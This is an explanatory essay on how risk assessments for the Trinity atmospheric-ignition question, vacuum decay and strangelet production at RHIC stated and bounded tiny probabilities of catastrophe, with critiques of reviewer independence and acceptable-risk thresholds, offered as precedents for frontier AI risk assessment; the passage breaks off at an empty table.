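# How collider and gain-of-function risk assessments handled tiny-probability catastrophes, and what frontier AI can take from them

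## Before 1999: atomic bombs, vacuum decay and how a tiny risk is stated

A few scientific projects have gone ahead after warnings that they had a very small chance of killing a large part of humanity or destroying the Earth. Two were particle colliders: the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which smashes gold nuclei together, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which mostly collides protons. Gain-of-function research in virology, which here means experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, drew similar warnings. In both fields, institutions commissioned studies of the danger, critics attacked the studies, and someone had to decide whether the work could continue. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given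 time, now publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk, and these older cases are among the few precedents they have.

In all these decisions, nobody can run the experiment to find out whether it would destroy the experimenters, because no one would be left to record that result. They have to rely on theory, calculation and similar events that have already happened in nature. The decision then depends heavily on how people state a tiny risk, and on who states it.

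### Bounds, estimates and expected deaths

A risk estimate is a figure for how likely an event is, while a risk bound is a ceiling on that probability, inferred from the event not having happened. Suppose a new type of aircraft makes 1,000 flights without a crash. If the true crash rate were 3 in 1,000, there would be only about a one in twenty chance of seeing no crashes, so the rate is probably lower. But the record is no evidence that the rate is anywhere near 3 in 1,000. It could be one in ten million, and for a danger that the laws of physics rule out, the rate would be zero.

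In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, revised in 2002, the theoretical physicist Adrian Kent relied heavily on this distinction when he examined the published bounds for RHIC. He granted that they were all consistent with no risk. But he thought that when a disaster would be this large and an upper bound is the only reassurance, people should assume the worst case and ask whether they would still go ahead if the risk were exactly at that bound.

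To compare small probabilities of catastrophe with ordinary harms, Kent used expected deaths, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. One group of physicists had put the chance that ten years of RHIC would destroy the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in fifty million. With about 6 billion people then alive, that bound corresponds to 120 expected deaths. Most people would ignore a one-in-fifty-million chance of dying, which Kent compares to an American's yearly risk of death by shark, but few governments would license a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. Kent argues for treating 120 expected deaths like 120 certain ones because people are normally averse to risk, so a gamble with a given average loss is at least as bad as losing that amount for sure.

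The figure of 120 is an upper limit on expected deaths, because it multiplies a bound on the risk by a population. It is not a forecast that anyone will die. Deciding whether the activity may go ahead also requires an acceptable-risk threshold, the level of risk above which it may not. Kent wanted people to agree on thresholds beforehand, so that nobody could choose one to fit a conclusion they had already reached.

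### Who has to convince whom

The burden of proof is the question of whether those who want to proceed or those who object must make the case, and to what standard. It matters more here than in most disputes because neither side can prove much. If objectors must demonstrate a danger, nearly every experiment will go ahead, but hardly any will if proponents must demonstrate perfect safety.

Scientists can make this choice without noticing, since "conservative" can describe either option. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) describes a disagreement from the start of the nuclear age. Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues to keep quiet about the idea of a neutron chain reaction. Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of one, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions.

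Members of the public who cannot check a calculation will look instead at who made it. A reviewer's independence from the assessed party depends on who appoints the reviewer, who pays, what career stake the reviewer has, and who controls publication. A reviewer can easily be independent in one of these respects but not in another. For example, a professor whose salary comes from elsewhere may still need the collider for her next ten years of papers, and a reviewer with nothing to gain may be writing for a client who can withhold the report.

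Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to conduct these debates. In *The Black Hole Case*, a law article about attempts to stop the LHC in court, Johnson (2009) doubted that a judge could find any. He wrote that every potential expert witness has either a scientific career to protect or a fear of falling into the abyss. Fear for their own lives does give reviewers a reason to be careful, but it will have little effect on a physicist who is already sure there is no danger.

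### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists under J. Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley to think about bomb design. Edward Teller was interested in using the heat of a fission bomb to start fusion in deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, and he asked what the same heat would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release a lot of energy. If that energy made neighbouring nuclei fuse as well, the reaction might keep spreading through the air.

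*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) contains the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the episode. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe examined whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller later had Emil Konopinski do a fuller calculation.

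The detailed version that survives is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote for Los Alamos National Laboratory in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They reasoned that burning can spread only if each new layer of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Fusion first releases its energy as the motion of the particles that fly out of the reaction. These particles heat the air around them, but part of their energy goes to electrons, and hot electrons radiate it away. Air is so transparent that the radiation escapes without warming anything nearby. If the hot region grows big enough for the radiation to strike electrons on its way out, even more energy is lost, because the radiation picks up energy from the electrons and carries it off. The three physicists found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature,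 so the reaction dies out.

Where they lacked knowledge, they followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react together, so they assumed that two nuclei reacted whenever they touched, and they deliberately chose a high figure for the energy each reaction released. They also checked the hydrogen in steam that a bomb might raise from the sea, and found that it added little to the danger.

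Even so, the margin was thin at one temperature. In a comment on the report, reprinted in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, the historian of nuclear weapons Alex Wellerstein notes that losses exceeded gains by a factor of only about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature. But that temperature, many tens of billions of degrees, was far beyond the reach of any weapon then in prospect.

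Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to propagate. But they allowed a distant possibility that some less simple mode of burning might sustain itself, and they warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, they called further work "highly desirable".

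Some of that work followed. According to Wellerstein, Teller asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo the problem from first principles in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and the group reached essentially the same conclusions. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the ocean would require twenty times its real deuterium content and a bomb vastly larger than anyone could build.

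### Three in a million

Kent could find no probability in the 1946 report, nor any result from which to derive one. The number that people remember comes from a magazine. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. As Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her, Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had proved the chance of vaporising the Earth to be more than about three in a million. The figure came out slightly lower, and the project went on. (Horgan turns this into odds of one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.)

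Taken at face value, this sentence contains both an estimate and a threshold, and the threshold is generous. Roughly 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. The threshold also seems inconsistent with another remark in Buck's article, where Compton says it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

Kent infers that Compton did give Buck the figure, because he never corrected her, and he had every reason to after a national magazine portrayed him as gambling with humanity. Compton lived until 1962, so he had time to correct her. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. But when Kent asked him in April 2000, through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

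Bethe was consistent about the physics in his later years. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in 1976. He had put it less strongly soon after the war, when Time reported him telling a Senate committee that setting fire to the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject and was playing down the concern there had been in 1945.

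Bethe also said that Compton never saw the calculations. Most likely, Compton had a rough threshold in mind and nobody ever calculated a probability to compare with it. Later writers have still proposed that AI developers compute a "Compton constant" for their own systems.

### Checking in secret

The Los Alamos check was not independent on any of the four counts. The project picked the analysts from its own staff and paid them. They had spent years trying to make the bomb work, and wartime secrecy kept outsiders from seeing the calculations. As late as 2002, Kent found that the laboratory's library no longer allowed access to the ignition report, which it had once made freely available.

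Ord gives the physicists credit for taking the worry seriously, which some teams would not have done. It also helps that Teller, who raised the alarm, put his name to the refutation. But Ord points out that the calculation got less outside review than an ordinary academic paper, that scientists who wanted the bomb for their country were open to motivated thinking, and that a few people in one nation were deciding for everyone.

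He adds a case in which the same community miscalculated. Los Alamos scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield 5 megatons. The actual yield was three times that, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on this calculation than on the earlier ignition calculation, and by then they knew more about fusion.

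The Bravo error damages the ignition argument less than it might, because it came from leaving a reaction out, while the ignition analysts exaggerated the reactions they were worried about. Still, a "less simple mode of burning" is the kind of thing an analysis can leave out. Ord suggests two remedies that would have been possible despite the secrecy: a red team told to make the strongest case against proceeding, and a second group working on the problem separately. Breit's recalculation, six years after the first test, came closest to the second.

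### Vacuum decay and the cosmic-ray argument

In a two-page *Nature* paper, *How stable is our vacuum?*, Hut and Rees (1983) asked whether a particle accelerator could destroy the vacuum. Physicists treat empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice, and ours may not be the state with the lowest energy. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. A vacuum in a similar condition is called "metastable", and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region of it into the lower state. That region would then grow at close to the speed of light. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability*, a later account of the work, that the change would release enormous energy and alter the particles that make up all known matter.

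Hut and Rees could not settle whether our vacuum is metastable, so they looked at collisions that had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles that cross space in all directions, and two of the most energetic ones occasionally collide, at energies of up to 10⁸ TeV (a TeV, or teraelectronvolt, is the usual unit for colliders). That is about seven million times the 14 TeV for which CERN later designed the LHC. Many such collisions have happened in our past light cone, the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. If any of them had set off the decay, the bubble would have reached us. A much weaker collision in a laboratory should therefore be safe too.

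This is the cosmic-ray argument in its simplest form: cosmic rays have caused similar or stronger collisions for billions of years without disaster, so the machine will not cause one. Like the aircraft's clean record, it puts an upper bound on the risk. It is valuable because it does not depend on the theory of the vacuum, which is still unsettled. Calculations with the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, leave open the possibility that our vacuum is metastable, but according to *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), a survey of experts, that conclusion depends on extrapolating far beyond the energies physicists can test. The argument is weaker for vacuum decay because observers exist only where the vacuum has held, which makes our survival poorer evidence of safety than a thousand safe flights.

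Protons are easier to assess than heavy nuclei, which are larger and more complex. Hut extended the count to heavy nuclei in a talk at Brookhaven in September 1983. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied on his result and restated it as about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei in our past light cone at RHIC's energy or above. There are about five gold nuclei for every million iron nuclei, and both nuclei in a collision must be gold, so that fraction is squared. After a further correction for gold's greater mass, Hut's formula gives roughly 10³⁵ gold collisions, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ that RHIC would make in ten years.

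Nobody had measured how common gold is among cosmic rays at those energies. The figure is an extrapolation from slower cosmic rays, and Hut himself thought it worth finding out what the fastest ones are made of. But even if gold were a million times rarer than the extrapolation implies, about 10²³ natural collisions would remain, hundreds of billions of times as many as RHIC planned.

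## 1999: the Brookhaven report on strangelets

By the time RHIC was ready to run in 1999, evidence from cosmic rays had largely ruled out vacuum decay, and the public alarm that year began with black holes. In March, *Scientific American* published an article about the collider by Madhusree Mukerjee, and several worried readers wrote in. One, Walter Wagner, asked whether RHIC could make a miniature black hole that would sink to the centre of the planet and consume it within minutes. He had calculated that the collider was too weak to do this, but acknowledged that his calculations might be wrong.

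The magazine printed his letter in July with a reply from Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (Held, 1999), a post to a physics mailing list, reproduced the exchange. Wilczek dismissed the danger of black holes because RHIC could not pack enough energy together to produce strong gravity. He then raised a danger Wagner had not asked about, the "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make strangelets, hypothetical small lumps of matter containing strange quarks. People might worry that a strangelet would convert all the matter around it, like ice-nine, the fictional substance that freezes any water it touches. Wilczek found this implausible because strangelets, if they exist, "are not aggressive" and would start out very small.

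On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran the story under a headline about a Big Bang machine that could destroy the Earth. One of the physicists it quoted, John Nelson, called a disaster astonishingly unlikely but added that he could not prove it. He later protested that the paper had misquoted him. Within a day or so, a reporter asked Brookhaven whether RHIC had made a black hole that swallowed John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane off Long Island.

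### The charge and the panel

John Marburger, the laboratory's director, issued a statement on 19 July. He wrote that responsible scientists had already examined the matter and found "no chance that any phenomenon produced by RHIC will lead to disaster". He also announced that he had asked experts to collect in one report "the arguments that address the safety" of each scenario. The experts were Robert Jaffe (chair) and Wit Busza of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek himself.

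With this charge, the laboratory accepted that it had to make a case for the collider's safety. But Marburger set no standard for the case to meet. He did not ask for a probability, name an acceptable-risk threshold or invite anyone to argue that the collider was dangerous. He told *Newsday* that he had wanted a "white paper" on the science, including why the wilder speculation was not credible. So the panel was writing up a conclusion that the director had already announced, and in practice the burden of proof fell on anyone who might later find a flaw in it. Within three days, a member of the public e-mailed a Brookhaven physicist to ask why Marburger needed experts to report on the chance of disaster if there was none.

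The review's timing was better than its mandate. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), the panel's report was on the web by 6 October, and RHIC did not begin collisions until the summer of 2000. A finding of danger could still have stopped the experiment, although the laboratory had celebrated the collider's commissioning two days before it announced the report.

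The panel was not independent of the laboratory or its funder. Marburger, the director of the laboratory under review, picked the members, and all four acknowledged grants from the Department of Energy, which also funded RHIC. Several also had a professional interest in the subject. Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets on Brookhaven's older accelerator, the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS). Jaffe had helped to develop the theory of strange matter, and during the review he told *Newsday* that the idea of a catastrophe was "preposterous". Wilczek had written a letter that helped to start the scare. The arrangements for publication were sound, because Marburger promised in advance to put the report on the laboratory's website and did so.

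Kapusta (2008) defends the panel as fair in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*. As far as he knew, Busza and Sandweiss had never worked in the same experimental collaboration, and Jaffe and Wilczek had never written a paper together before this one. He adds that physicists enjoy challenging each other's calculations. This suggests that the four were independent of one another, but a critic would worry more about whether they were independent of Brookhaven. Still, it would have been hard to review strangelets without someone like Jaffe, who had co-written one of the 1984 papers that made physicists take them seriously.

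Brookhaven was also much more open than the laboratory at Berkeley had been two decades earlier. In 1974 the physicists T. D. Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested that compressed nuclei might settle into a super-dense state, possibly more stable than ordinary matter, and Berkeley's Bevalac accelerator was about to start compressing nuclei. Kapusta recounts that a committee that included Lee discussed the danger for a day and a half in January 1978. The members agreed unanimously that the Bevalac needed no special precautions, partly because cosmic rays of similar energy had struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Few physicists ever saw their one-page paper, and when Kapusta later asked the laboratory for a copy, the director's office could not find one.

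### Black holes and a wrong number

Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) reported that the Brookhaven panel found disaster "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both". The panel spent little time on black holes. RHIC's collisions would have more total energy than those of any earlier accelerator, but far less than a bat hitting a fastball. Energy has to be concentrated in a tiny volume to set off exotic physics, and other colliders had already smashed individual quarks together harder than RHIC would.

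Busza and colleagues measured the strength of gravity with the ratio 2GM/Rc², where M is the mass packed into a region of size R, G is Newton's constant and c is the speed of light. When the ratio reaches 1, light cannot escape and the region is a black hole. To err on the high side, they assumed that all the energy of a collision would fit in a region the thickness of one flattened nucleus, and they got a ratio of 10⁻²².

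That number is wrong. They used a mass equivalent to 10⁴ GeV (a GeV is a thousandth of a TeV) and a size of 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres, which give about 3 × 10⁻³³. Kapusta's figures support the smaller value. He gives a radius of 10⁻³⁴ femtometres for a black hole with the energy of a RHIC collision and 7 femtometres for a gold nucleus, and the ratio is similar once the nucleus is flattened a hundredfold.

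The mistake exaggerates gravity by a factof tens of billions, so correcting it strengthens the conclusion. Still, four eminent physicists overlooked it in a report on whether the Earth would survive, and left it in their revised text the following year. Siegfried (2002) then gave the same factor, 10²², in the popular book *Strange Matter*, which says RHIC would fall short of a black hole by a factor of at least "10 billion trillion".

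### What a dangerous strangelet would need

Protons and neutrons are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so packing many together forces some into higher-energy states. A third kind, the strange quark, would have its own low-energy states to fill, but it is heavier, and the extra mass requires energy. Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 suggested that filling those states might lower the total energy even after accounting for the extra mass. In that case a lump with roughly equal numbers of all three kinds would be more stable than an ordinary nucleus. Ordinary nuclei would not turn into such lumps by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to change into strange quarks at the same moment.

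A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nearby nucleus, because nuclei are positively charged. This would leave the strangelet positively charged, but it could then capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb another nucleus. Busza and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth. Three physicists at CERN, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), calculated in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that a strangelet that reached about a third of a billionth of a gram would be heavy enough to fall through solid matter to the centre of the Earth. Its growth might eventually leave a ball about 100 metres in radius with nearly the mass of the planet.

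The Brookhaven panel listed four conditions for such a disaster, and it doubted every one of them.

Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without the enormous pressure found inside a neutron star. The panel called this unlikely but not impossible. Gluons, the particles that carry the force between quarks, should on average push the quarks in strange matter apart. Experimenters have also searched ordinary materials for strangelets, which would resemble extremely heavy isotopes, and found none.

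Small lumps would have to last too, because two gold nuclei together contain only 394 nucleons (protons and neutrons). A small lump has a large surface for its volume, which raises its energy per nucleon, so the panel did not expect lumps of fewer than about 10 to 30 nucleons to be stable. To do harm, however, a strangelet would need to survive only about a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to come to rest in the surrounding material.

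To cause a catastrophe, a strangelet's most stable charge would have to be negative. The charges of equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would cancel to zero, but the strange quark is heavier and therefore probably a little scarcer, which leaves a positive charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, gather a cloud of electrons and behave like an ordinary atom. Very strong gluon forces could make the charge negative, but they would also tend to break the strangelet up. Jes Madsen of the University of Aarhus strengthened this part of the safety case in 2000. According to Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets*, his results show that medium-sized strangelets must be positive, while light ones are extremely unstable and heavy ones are hard to make in a collision.

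RHIC would also have to produce a strangelet. Strangelets are cold and loosely bound, and the collisions are at least ten times too hot for them, so the panel compared the task to making an ice cube in a furnace. A negatively charged strangelet is even harder to make because it needs more strange quarks. A 20-nucleon lump needs 12 strange quarks for a charge of +4 and 22 for a charge of −1.

To estimate the chance of producing a strangelet, the panel used a model in which particles leaving a collision happen to stick together. Experiments at the AGS had shown that each extra proton or neutron makes a lump about 50 times rarer, and the panel assumed that each strange quark makes it another 5 times rarer. A lump of 20 nucleons with 22 strange quarks would then form once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making at least one is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

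Unlike the cosmic-ray figures, this is a risk estimate, and it is only as reliable as the model, which was designed for ordinary nuclei and closely related ones. Direct searches for strangelets could not confirm an estimate this small. At best they showed that fewer than one collision in 10⁹ produces a strangelet, a limit that would still allow RHIC to make up to 200.

### What the survival of the Moon rules out

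The panel used natural cosmic-ray collisions to check its theory. The Moon was a better test than the Earth because it has no atmosphere. A heavy cosmic ray that reaches the Earth usually hits light nuclei in the air, but on the Moon it can strike iron in the soil.

About 5 × 10¹² iron nuclei hit the Moon every second with at least 10 GeV per nucleon, roughly the energy of the AGS. Iron makes up about 1.2% of the atoms in lunar soil, so around 6 × 10¹⁰ of these hits each second are between two iron nuclei. Over five billion years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷ seconds, that comes to about 10²⁸ collisions, and none has turned the Moon into strange matter.

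RHIC's collisions would be between gold nuclei and far more violent. Because its beams meet head-on, a cosmic ray needs about 20,000 GeV per nucleon to hit a stationary nucleus equally hard. Few cosmic rays have that much energy, and gold is about 100,000 times rarer among them than iron. There is another loss to allow for, since a strangelet made on the Moon would plough on into the soil and probably break up before it stopped. The panel reduced its counts by a factor of a million to cover this. The revised text then gives these upper bounds on the chance that RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet in ten years:

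| Collisions assumed able to make strangelets | Number on the Moon in 5 billion years | Upper bound for RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no limit at all) |

Busza and colleagues favoured the figure of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold. Both judgements are reasonable, but they come from the theory that the Moon's survival was supposed to test. If we count only gold collisions at RHIC's energy, the Moon's survival puts no limit on the risk.

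### Strangelets made at rest

Dar and colleagues found a worse problem with using the Moon as evidence. A strangelet should be about as fragile as a nucleus, so it can survive hitting one only if it moves slower than about a tenth of the speed of light. When a cosmic ray strikes the Moon, it carries the debris forward. A strangelet formed in the middle of the collision would travel at nearly the speed of light and would almost certainly break up in the soil. At RHIC the two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so the same strangelet would be nearly at rest in the laboratory. If strangelets form only in the middle of collisions, the Moon's survival is no evidence that RHIC is safe. Their breaking up would also explain why earlier accelerators, which fired nuclei at fixed targets, had done no harm.

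Conventional theory instead predicts that strangelets would emerge mostly among the fast fragments. Dar and colleagues assumed the worst case anyway and looked for a natural counterpart to a collider. They found one in heavy cosmic rays that collide almost head-on in space with nearly equal energies. Such collisions are extremely rare, but the galaxy is large and old enough for many to have happened.

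The calculation uses p for the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet, and counts only collisions in space between nuclei at least as heavy as lead, at RHIC's energy or above. Over 10 billion years, these would leave 10⁻⁴¹p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from gas that once filled about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain 10¹⁶p strangelets on average. One would be enough to consume the star and release at least as much energy as a supernova.

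A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars and fewer than five supernovae in a thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were increasing that rate by half, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the bound for ten years is 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in fifty million, which Kent converted into 120 expected deaths.

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". This is an odd way to describe the result, because their bound reaches 1 after 500 million years and so no longer excludes a disaster at all. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero proposed a more careful wording in his essay *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001). He preferred to say that any catastrophe would take at least something like a hundred million years to emerge.

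Dar and colleagues also considered stars that burn up too slowly to look like supernovae. Such stars would make galaxies visibly brighter, and the bound is the same, or a hundred times weaker on their most pessimistic assumption about how fast a strangelet consumes a star. The method gives a much weaker bound for the LHC, which would also collide lead nuclei for part of its time. Cosmic rays that match its energy are so rare that the safety margin shrinks by a factor of 53,000, leaving a bound of about one in a thousand over ten years. They advised improving on that bound before the LHC ran.

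The Brookhaven panel thought all this far too cautious. If iron nuclei at AGS energies can also make strangelets, the supernova bound for RHIC drops below 10⁻²¹. But critics soon pointed out that there is no bound at all if a strangelet lives long enough to do damage at RHIC but decays in space before any star sweeps it up. Dar and colleagues conceded that an ad hoc hypothesis could always get round their argument. Their own example was a strangelet that stops growing at about the mass of the Earth, which would leave most stars looking normal. They calculated that this would require the constants of nature to be tuned to one part in 10⁴⁹.

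These three also had a stake in the outcome. They were working at CERN, which had its own heavy-ion experiment to protect, and they thanked Jaffe for discussions. But Brookhaven had not appointed them, and they weakened the Moon argument more than anyone on the official panel did.

### Would everything have to be wrong at once?

Busza and colleagues relied on several arguments rather than a single bound. A catastrophe would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last, their charge to be negative, and RHIC to produce one, which a model with generous assumptions predicts once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. Several robust theoretical arguments would have to be wrong at once. To fit the lunar evidence, a catastrophe would also require further assumptions, such as that strangelets form only from very heavy nuclei, only at RHIC's energy and only at rest. A loophole in a bound removes one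 source of reassurance but does not make a strangelet more likely.

There was also experimental evidence. By Dar and colleagues' figures, RHIC would need a hundred years to produce as many collisions as one CERN experiment, NA50, had already recorded with lead. Those collisions had less energy than RHIC's, which the panel said made them a better place to look for strangelets. This case gave the physicists good reason to feel confident.

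Whether the arguments are independent is less clear. Calogero objected to colleagues' proposals to multiply the small probabilities together. A dangerous strangelet would contain hundreds of quarks, and nobody could reliably calculate how so many behave together. Unexpected behavior might make the predictions about stability, charge and production all wrong at once. Multiplying a theoretical probability by an empirical one would be an even clearer mistake. If someone knows that a box holds one black ball and one white, and has drawn black in half of many attempts, both facts support putting the chance of black at a half, and multiplying the two halves to get a quarter would be wrong.

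Connections between the conditions can also strengthen the panel's case. Gluon forces strong enough to make strange matter negatively charged would also tend to break it apart, so it is less likely to be both negative and stable than if the two conditions were unrelated. The argument about production is fairly separate, because even if dangerous strangelets can exist, RHIC would still have to form one in the heat of a collision. But the panel's 2 × 10⁻³⁵ is the chance of making one if its model is right, and nobody had estimated the chance that the model was wrong.

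Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, two physicists who commented on both studies in *Nature*, did not think it was enough to show that a disaster required several unlikely conditions. Calogero quotes them listing these conditions, from strangelets existing at all to RHIC producing one, and then objecting: "The word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough". They wanted numbers, and they found them in the cosmic-ray bounds. They endorsed both the Moon argument and the supernova argument, without mentioning that the second paper had undermined the first. They found it reassuring that "someone has bothered to calculate" the risks. Glashow had himself published on strange matter with De Rújula in 1984.

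The panel soon put less weight on the cosmic-ray argument. Its first report concluded that cosmic-ray collisions "provide ample reassurance", but in the revised text Busza and colleagues wrote that they did not consider these empirical analyses central to the case for safety. Kent pointed out this change in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

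## 2000 to 2005: the critics of the Brookhaven report

Adrian Kent became the most persistent critic of the RHIC bounds, though he never claimed that the collider was dangerous. He accepted that there were good arguments for a risk of zero or close to it. But the Brookhaven panel and the CERN group had both suggested that the cosmic-ray bounds were reassuring enough on their own, so Kent set the other arguments aside to examine that claim. He concluded that the bounds were not nearly reassuring enough.

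### "A comfortable margin of error"

In their first report, Busza and colleagues supposed that RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, and calculated how many should then have formed and survived on the Moon. Under their preferred assumptions, the answer was about 5 billion. It fell to 50,000 if only nuclei as heavy as gold could make dangerous strangelets, and to 10,000 if iron nuclei could make them but only at RHIC's energy. They wrote that even these two cases left "a comfortable margin of error".

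A margin of 10,000 amounts to an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the risk, which allows 600,000 expected deaths. Kent thought nobody sane would offer the public that figure as reassurance, and he suspected that the panel had confused itself. In a note added in 2015, he guessed how. If a catastrophe at RHIC were almost certain, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets would have formed on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving them all would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe. But if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets falls to one and the Moon's chance of survival rises to e⁻¹, or 37%, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

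In the same note, Kent corrects an error of his own. Earlier versions of his paper gave the weakest bound as 1 in 5,000 in the first report and 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the revised one. Eric Johnson, who wrote *The Black Hole Case*, queried the figures, and Kent found that he had doubled them. The revised report gives 10⁻⁵, which confirms his correction of the second figure.

The panel had made a similar slip about the supernova bound, which it described as 10⁸ times below the value required for the safety of RHIC. A risk at that value would mean a dangerous strangelet about once every five years.

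### The second version

Busza and colleagues revised their report in July 2000, after Kent complained, and they thanked him for correspondence on risk analysis. Their new lunar bounds were ten times tighter. The first version had allowed for strangelets breaking up in the lunar soil but ignored that, on the same assumptions, many of RHIC's own strangelets would break up before coming to rest.

They also dropped the remark about a comfortable margin and declined to decide "what is an acceptable upper limit" on the risk. They conceded that someone who assumed the worst at every step could get around all the cosmic-ray evidence. But they called it bizarre to assume that strangelets form only at rest, and highly contrived to assume that they decay before reaching a star.

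Busza and colleagues had declined to say how much risk is acceptable, but they still wrote in their summary that the cosmic-ray data, read with the best available physics, showed the probability of a catastrophe to be "negligibly small". Whether a probability is negligible depends on how much risk is acceptable.

Kent considered the revision an adequate scientific response, but he was troubled that, as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to renew the authorisation or to tell the press that the case had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. The assessment had also assumed that RHIC would run for ten years, and every bound in it loosens as the number of collisions grows. Gizmodo later reported that Johnson and Michael Baram had pointed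 out that the collider was entering its 15th year.

### From 120 deaths to one in 10¹⁵

Kent then asked how small a bound would have to be. With 6 billion people alive, the expected deaths stay below one only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The CERN bound allows 120 expected deaths, so it is more than a hundred times too weak. Kent guessed that most people would let RHIC go ahead only if it were certain to kill fewer than about ten people.

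*New Scientist* reported in October 2000 that Álvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN authors, found it "absurd" to multiply a bound on the risk by the world's population. Kent's complaint was that the physicists had presented the bound by itself as proof of safety, and anyone who does that has to accept whatever the bound allows. De Rújula's objection would have been reasonable if Kent had offered the 120 deaths as a forecast, but he hadn't.

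Defenders of RHIC could combine the bound with the theory instead of relying on the bound alone. Kent agreed that the two together might make a compelling case, though he had not seen anyone set it out in print. He warned that the argument would need care, because the bounds also depend on theoretical assumptions and might fail if the theory did.

For a standard to compare the bounds with, Kent turned to a hazard that governments already regulated. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had a rule about rare natural events that could cause serious harm at a nuclear waste site. The risk of such an event had to be below 10⁻⁶ a year. It would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent took five as a representative number. The sum is then short:

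- The rule allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year.
- Divided among 6 × 10⁹ people, that gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year, as the highest tolerable chance of killing everyone.

None of the RHIC bounds comes close to this.

| Source of the bound | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound | Yearly risk as a multiple of 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
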